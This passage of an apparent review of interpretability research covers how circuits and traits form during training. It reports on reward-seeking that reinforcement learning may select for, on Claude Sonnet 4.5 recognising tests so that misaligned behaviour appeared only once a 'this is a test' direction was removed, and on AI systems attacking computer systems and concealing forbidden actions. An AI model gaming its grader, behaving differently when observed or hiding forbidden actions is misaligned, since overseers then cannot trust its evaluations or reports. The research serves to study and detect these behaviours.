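$$\Delta H = H(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - H(x_t \mid x_{\setminus t})$$

The first term is the uncertainty about token $x_t$ given only the text before it, and the second is the uncertainty given everything except $x_t$. If the earlier text leaves four equally likely words (2 bits) and the later text rules out two of them (leaving 1 bit), the gap is 1 bit. The gap was positive for Countdown and infilling, but not for the other two tasks.

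For each model and task, the researchers used EAP-IG to estimate the effect of connections between components, and selected the 1,000 connections with the largest estimated effects. EAP-IG is one of the gradient-based methods that Li and Subramani tested. The researchers also calculated the average layer of the important components, weighted by importance. The number of shared connections in the table is calculated from the overlap that Kong, Lee and Jo report, and each pair of figures gives the values before and after conversion.

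| Task | Base model | Shared connections (of 1,000) | Average layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Qwen | about 320 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 96% → 90% |
| Indirect object | LLaMA | about 160 | 18.2 → 19.8 | 97% → 88% |
| Greater-than | Qwen | about 450 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 96% → 92% |
| Greater-than | LLaMA | about 100 | 17.3 → 11.7 | 94% → 83% |
| Countdown | Qwen | about 16 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 24% → 48% |
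| Countdown | LLaMA | about 60 | 17.1 → 5.3 | 25% → 32% |
| Infilling | Qwen | about 370 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 63% → 75% |
| Infilling | LLaMA | about 35 | 13.1 → 3.9 | 64% → 70% |

The important computation moved about 9 to 12 layers earlier on Countdown and infilling, and accuracy rose. On indirect object identification, it moved slightly later and accuracy fell. The greater-than task was in between, with a shift of about 4 to 6 layers. Kong, Lee and Jo conclude that conversion largely preserves circuits, or changes them modestly, when the earlier text is enough to solve the task, and reorganises them when the task depends on the whole sequence.

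The depth figures support this conclusion better than the shared connections do. The Qwen pair shares more connections on infilling, a supposedly reorganised task, than on indirect object identification, a supposedly preserved one. At best, the two models share fewer than half of their connections. Some of this may be measurement error, since Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG and another method gave quite different circuits for the same task in the same model. But measurement error would not move the computation towards the early layers on two particular tasks in both pairs of models. The shift also persisted with different prompts and with smaller circuits, and ablations supported the importance of the structures the method found.

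One plausible explanation is that an autoregressive model has no circuits for using later text, because it can never attend to it. Once attention runs in both directions, the first layers can start to combine information from the whole sequence. Conversion could have built the new circuit partly from early heads and MLPs that used to do something else. To test this, researchers would have to track those components through the conversion and check what they did before it.

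The study may also understate the change on Countdown, because it examined only the problems that both models solved, about 500 out of 2,500. Dream solved nearly 1,200, so the analysis left out more than half of its successes, including every problem that only Dream solved. Conversion changes the training data and the way the model produces text as well as the loss, so Kong, Lee and Jo do not attribute the reorganisation to any one of these changes.

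### Small weight changes in reinforcement learning

Sagnik Mukherjee and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning changed only about 5 to 30% of a language model's weights and left the rest effectively the same. The small number of changed weights is poor evidence that reinforcement learning leaves most circuits alone.

A weight that appears unchanged may have changed too little to register. Many models store their weights in a 16-bit format, bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of less than about half that can be lost to rounding. At a learning rate of one millionth, which is typical for reinforcement learning, a weight might need about 60 steps in the same direction before its stored value changes.

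*The Path Not Taken* uses this rounding to help explain why the updates look sparse. In its *three-gate theory*, each update changes the model's output probabilities only a little, the geometry of the pretrained weights steers the update away from their dominant directions, and limited precision hides the smallest changes. According to the paper, ordinary fine-tuning targets those dominant directions, which would also help explain why models forget less under reinforcement learning.

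Another way to measure an update is by its *rank*, the number of independent directions it involves. The update to a weight matrix has rank one if it has the form

$$\Delta W = \sigma\, u v^{\top}$$

For an input $x$, a rank-one update to a weight matrix adds $\sigma (v \cdot x)\, u$ to the output, so the amount of the direction $u$ it adds is proportional to how much of the direction $v$ is present in the input. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that the dominant rank-one part of the update from reinforcement learning was enough to recover over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. This part also changed almost linearly during training, so the researchers could estimate the final update from a short early stretch of training. This made training up to 2.5 times as fast and kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance. The first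 experiments covered 8 models and 7 training algorithms, and a 2026 version of the paper extended them to 13 models and 10 algorithms.

Low rank and sparsity are different properties. In a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a rank-one update can change all one million weights, while an update that changes only the 1,000 weights on the diagonal can have full rank even though it leaves 99.9% of the weights unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues found that their sparse updates had nearly full rank. That finding is compatible with the 99% result if most of the update has little effect on performance.

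We can't tell from either property whether a circuit is new. Suppose a model has a direction $v$ that is active when a calculation looks wrong, and a direction $u$ that makes it start again, but nothing connects them. A single rank-one update can connect them, forming a new circuit from old features, much like the one that Ward and colleagues' backtracking experiment suggests. Conversely, training could change every weight slightly and leave all the circuits intact. Abilities can also change suddenly while the update grows linearly, since a circuit's output can jump while its parts grow smoothly. To establish reuse after reinforcement learning, researchers would need ablations and patching between the original and trained models, as in the work on entity tracking.

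### Which traits reinforcement learning makes more common

Some researchers study which behaviours spread during reinforcement learning without looking for the circuits behind them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. A trait could be a habit of checking one's work or of reasoning about what the grader will reward. The researchers have tested the framework on several reinforcement-learning setups.

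The basic idea of selection is easiest to see in the replicator equation from evolutionary biology. Let $p$ be the share of a model's answers that show a trait, $R_1$ the average reward for those answers, and $R_0$ the average reward for the others. With time in suitable units,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(R_1 - R_0)$$

The trait becomes more common if answers that show it get more reward, even if the trait didn't cause the difference. If no answer shows it, $p$ is zero and there is nothing to reinforce. The equation implies that the log-odds of the trait, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, rise at a constant rate as long as the difference in reward stays the same.

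Van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. (An *environment* is a kind of task together with its grader.) A simplified calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose there are 1,000 updates in total, divided equally among the environments. A local trick benefits only from updates in its own environment, while a general strategy benefits from all of them. Let each useful update raise a strategy's log-odds by 0.01, and let each strategy start in 0.1% of answers. Considered separately, they end up at these rates:

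| Environments | Updates in each | Local trick | General strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 96% | 96% |
| 2 | 500 | 13% | 96% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.3% | 96% |

With ten environments, no local trick gets enough training to become common. The calculation assumes that the general strategy helps equally in every environment and that every update to it carries over fully to the others. If updates carry over only partly, the general strategy's advantage is smaller.

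*Physics of RL*, a related toy model, relaxes some of these assumptions. A model can answer with or without reasoning about reward, and it can get better at solving tasks either way. Each skill has its own learning speed, and improvements carry over partly from one environment to another. In a single environment, reward-seeking can become dominant if it works better from the start and the local skill doesn't catch up too fast, or if it improves much faster. With more environments, it can become dominant from a lower starting rate if it has an average advantage in skill and carries over at least as well as the local skills do. But the toy model assumes that getting better at a task in one way doesn't help with the other, which its author considers unrealistic. A general strategy also isn't necessarily a reward-seeking one, since varied training should favour arithmetic for the same reason.

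Experiments on whether real models become reward-seeking have given mixed results. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of one reinforcement-learning run that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader wanted. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with public Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways for the failed replication to show that the first result was wrong, or that the variety of training explains the difference.

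Researchers could test the prediction directly by training copies of one model with the same total compute, some on few environments and others on many, and comparing how often each copy seeks reward. They could then patch components between environments within each copy. If a reward-seeking copy used the same components in every environment, the trait would correspond to a shared circuit. If it used different components, the same outward behaviour would have formed several times.

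## What the study of formation contributes to understanding and safety

A prediction such as the one about reward-seeking is most useful to a developer before a training run ends. Researchers hope that studying how features and circuits form will help them make such predictions, train networks whose circuits are easier to read, and tell good explanations of a model from bad ones.

### Forecasting a capability before it appears

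Pretraining loss falls predictably as developers add compute, but a model's score on a particular task can stay at chance for a long time before it starts to rise. While every existing model scores at chance, developers have no trend to extrapolate. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, addressed this by fine-tuning weak models on the task. Fine-tuned models start to improve at a higher pretraining loss, that is, in weaker models, than models that only see a few examples in their prompt. With more fine-tuning data, the improvement starts at an even higher loss.

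They treat the score as flat until the pretraining loss $L$ falls below some level $E$, after which it rises in a straight line:

$$\text{score} = A \max(E - L,\, 0) + B$$

Here $B$ is the score before any improvement and $A$ is the slope. They then fit a formula for how $E$ depends on the number of fine-tuning examples $D$,

$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

and extrapolate it down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. Suppose the fit gives $k = 0.05$, $\alpha = 1$ and $C = 1.8$:

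| Examples | Loss at which the score starts to rise |
|---|---|
| 4,000 (fine-tuning) | 2.21 |
| 1,000 (fine-tuning) | 2.15 |
| 250 (fine-tuning) | 2.08 |
| 5 (prompt only) | 1.88, extrapolated |

A researcher whose best model has a loss of 2.0 could measure the first three rows but not the last. With only a prompt, that model would still score at chance, and the formula predicts prompting will begin to work at a loss of 1.88.

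Snell and colleagues tested the method on checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The four benchmarks covered school mathematics, academic knowledge, common sense and judgements of grammar. The predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value on all four. In some cases, the method needed only models trained with a quarter of the compute at which the capability appeared.

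A fourfold lead is modest, since developers often scale up by more than that between generations of models. Loss also falls so slowly with compute that an error of 0.1 in loss can correspond to a severalfold difference in compute, though many of the errors were much smaller. More fundamentally, the method needs a defined task with training examples, so developers can't use it to anticipate a capability that nobody has thought to test.

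The method also doesn't use the model's internals. It may work because a weak model already has some parts of the necessary circuit, and a circuit forms much sooner when fewer parts are missing. If so, the amount of fine-tuning a checkpoint needs would be a rough progress measure that doesn't require knowing the mechanism.

Researchers have mostly applied measures based on a model's internals in retrospect. Restricted loss revealed the addition circuit thousands of epochs before test accuracy jumped, but only because researchers already knew which frequencies to keep. The formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted for induction heads is closer to a forecast, since it uses batch size and text length to predict the step at which the heads begin to form, but it covers only one circuit that researchers already understood. The LLC requires no prior knowledge of a circuit, but it identifies a stage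 only once the stage is ending. A more promising approach might be to work out a mechanism in a small model and then watch for it while training a larger one, though this would work only if the larger model used a similar mechanism.

### Training a transformer with mostly zero weights

Instead of trying to untangle a finished network, developers could train one that is less tangled. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small transformers similar to GPT-2, which they trained on Python code. Each training step works as follows:

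1. The optimiser updates all the weights as usual, including those that are currently zero.
2. In each weight matrix, the training program keeps the weights that are largest in absolute size and sets the rest to zero. It keeps the same fraction in every matrix.
3. The program lowers this fraction gradually over training, from all the weights to a fixed target. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains.

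For example, suppose a matrix has four weights, 0.42, −0.03, 0.11 and −0.38, and can keep two. The program keeps 0.42 and −0.38, the two largest in magnitude, and sets the others to zero. It does this at every step, so a removed weight can return only if a single update makes it larger in magnitude than one of the kept weights. A connection removed late in training probably doesn't often return.

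The zero weights force each neuron to read from and write to only a few channels (single numbers) of the residual stream. Spreading a concept over many channels would use up scarce connections, so training favours compact representations. Gao and colleagues also set about three quarters of the activations to zero at each point where the model reads or writes.

To measure the effect, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could reach a loss of 0.15, or roughly 86% probability on the right choice, with everything outside that part fixed at its average activity. At a comparable pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary dense model. Some of this difference may arise because the search looked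 only for circuits made of single neurons and channels, so it could miss a compact mechanism in the dense model that runs along other directions.

One of the circuits determines whether the model closes a string with a single or double quotation mark. A neuron in the first layer responds to both kinds of opening mark, and a second neuron is positive for one kind and negative for the other. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and channels) and 9 connections. Without those nodes, the model does much worse on the task.

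Another circuit determines whether a list should close with two brackets because it is nested or one because it is flat. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head tests whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Gao and colleagues realised that this circuit should misclassify long nested lists, because the average falls as the list grows. In a 10-token list, the average is 0.2 if the list is nested and 0.1 if it is flat, but in a nested list of 40 tokens it is only 0.05. The model did fail on longer lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence of understanding than the size of the circuit, because the explanation predicted a mistake that the researchers had not yet seen.

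Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, choosing them because they seemed simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's work. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends interpretation from circuits to single weights. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in a dense Pythia model with 70 million parameters.

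These models need a lot of compute for what they can do. At a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Increasing the total size while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but training still computes a gradient for every weight. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a model with 10 million nonzero weights needs gradients for 10 billion. Gao and colleagues have not gone beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

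They therefore also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at every layer. If the translation is good enough, researchers could study the sparse model to learn about the dense one. The results are preliminary, and the approach reintroduces a problem that sparse autoencoders have, which is that the readable substitute may not compute things the way the original does.

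An easier way to shape training is to block one unwanted feature. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes a project by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang on fine-tuning data in which every example contains a misleading cue, so the cue can't be filtered out. Casademunt and Juang removed the directions for the unwanted concept from the model's activations during fine-tuning, so that training could not build on them. They used this method to prevent emergent misalignment. It requires knowing which concept to block, but it works on an ordinary pretrained model and leaves the data unchanged.

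### Checking an explanation at other checkpoints and seeds

An explanation can be accurate for one model and still describe an accident of its training. At the end of training, attention head 13.7 in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model carries the subject's grammatical number to the verb, but at step 2,000 it had almost no role in this. The broader claim that some attention head in a late layer carries the number holds at both points. Repeating an analysis at other checkpoints and with other seeds therefore shows which parts of an explanation are general.

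A few repetitions can be quite informative. If an explanation is true of only half of all training runs, it has a 25% chance of holding in two more seeds by luck, but only about a 3% chance of holding in five. The best example so far is indirect object identification, where the algorithm stayed much the same across several sizes of Pythia model while the heads that carried it out changed. The bracket-counting result was checked across models in a similar way, and the predicted mistake also appeared in dense models. But vague explanations pass such tests too easily, so researchers would have to prefer explanations that hold widely and also rule something out.

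For safety, the property that matters may be one that only a single model has. A backdoor planted in one model probably won't exist in a version trained with another seed, but an auditor still has to find it. If an explanation of one model fails for another seed, researchers can't generalise from it as far, but it may still be true of the first model.

Cost also limits the method, because each additional seed of a large model requires another pretraining run. Checkpoints are much cheaper because developers save them anyway.

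### Where one circuit ends

Researchers must decide which components belong to a circuit before they can date its formation, measure its size or compare it across seeds. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that this decision is the main unsolved problem. The essay began as an attempt to reconcile circuits with gradient descent through "circuit Darwinism", the idea that circuits are units of selection that training keeps or eliminates. CarolusRenniusVitellius had assumed that a precise definition of a circuit could come later, but now thinks the lack of one is the source of the confusion.

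The essay offers two pictures of where circuits come from. In the "prune" picture, training removes most of a large stock of possible circuits, much as in the lottery ticket hypothesis. In the "precipitate" picture, a circuit gradually condenses out of a diffuse mixture. Both assume that one circuit can be told apart from another. According to the essay, circuit Darwinism makes very different predictions depending on how exactly one defines a circuit and its environment.

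Even the sparse models have this problem. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 presumably serve other purposes, so training on other kinds of code can change these components too. In dense models, it is much harder to tell where a circuit ends. Following the largest weights isn't enough to find out, because two strongly connected components may never be active together. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports that Anthropic's researchers had found many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused across millions of tokens.

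Researchers usually set a threshold to decide which components belong to a circuit, but different thresholds can give different accounts of when the circuit formed, even with the same measurements. Suppose a previous-token head forms at step 1,000 because it helps the model use pairs of words, and an induction head that reads from it forms at step 2,000. The induction circuit began to form at step 1,000 if the previous-token head belongs to it, but formed at step 2,000 if that head is a general-purpose part that the circuit uses.

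CarolusRenniusVitellius starts from the intuition that the parts of a circuit "live together, die together" and suggests working backwards, by looking for components that training selects together and calling those a circuit. Saved checkpoints make this partly testable. In the agreement circuit, most of the important neurons stayed the same after step 18,000, but the task of carrying their signal kept moving from one head to another. By this criterion the neurons and the heads belong to different units, even though they carry out the computation together. The criterion may therefore be better at finding parts with a common history than at finding complete computations.

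### The dispute over research priorities

Interpretability teams disagree about how much effort this kind of research deserves. The ambitious programme aims to reverse-engineer a model's computations completely. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary of the work by Gao and colleagues, acknowledges that this approach has been less immediately useful than reading a model's written reasoning. But models may stop writing down the reasoning that matters, and an explanation built from the smallest components should need fewer assumptions. The summary calls the work "a very ambitious bet". Cammarata is more optimistic because he thinks researchers can already interpret most neurons in ordinary models without untangling them first.

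Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from complete reverse-engineering over the previous year. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team writes that it was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own. It now tests its research on *proxy tasks*, which are measurable problems on current models that stand in for problems the team expects with future ones.

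Their main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had dropped to 0%, largely because it recognised the tests. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for "this is a test" from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The team derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and did not need a full account of the circuit.

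The DeepMind team doubts that inherently interpretable models will become cheap enough for frontier use, and is sceptical of basic science without clear milestones. It also holds projects on toy models and tiny language models to a higher standard, because the quirks of these models may not carry over to larger ones. Most of the detailed evidence on formation comes from such models. But the team doesn't want ambitious work to stop, and says it would welcome a method from singular learning theory that demonstrably worked. It accepts falsifiable predictions as proxy tasks, and many experiments on formation could supply them.

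Critics object to judging research by its expected impact. In the Alignment Forum discussion of the DeepMind post, one commenter argued that nobody can plan the uses of the most important discoveries in advance, citing Newton and Darwin. Another replied that most progress comes from incremental work. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that if every method has to beat simpler ones that ignore the model's internals, the methods that survive will be those that score well, whether or not they produce understanding.

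Hoogland, Wang, Murfet and others pursue the developmental programme, which starts from how models learn. It aims to detect and interpret structure as it forms, and eventually to use that knowledge to influence training. The case for it is that much of the reason a behaviour developed is missing from the finished model, and that developers can still change the outcome during training. Pragmatic researchers could reasonably reply that the programme's measurements have led to few interventions, and those mostly on very small models.

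Anthropic's position has also changed. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained on 3 December that over the past year the team had moved from focusing mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers need ways to monitor internal activity directly. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this kind of unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models. Another reason is the need to find out why AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The team is still doing basic research on how models think and generalise.

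The pragmatic programmes still include questions about formation. DeepMind's researchers searched transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning for signs that this training causes models to recognise tests, and found some test recognition. In another project they supervised, Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin had a base model write the answers while a reasoning model decided only when the base model should backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which suggests that its training had largely taught it when to use an ability it already had.

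Lindsey's list also includes finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour and anticipating how training will shape alignment. Finding a root cause in training usually requires earlier checkpoints and the data the model saw between them. Anthropic and other developers have both for their own models, but outside researchers mostly have them only for open models such as Pythia and OLMo.
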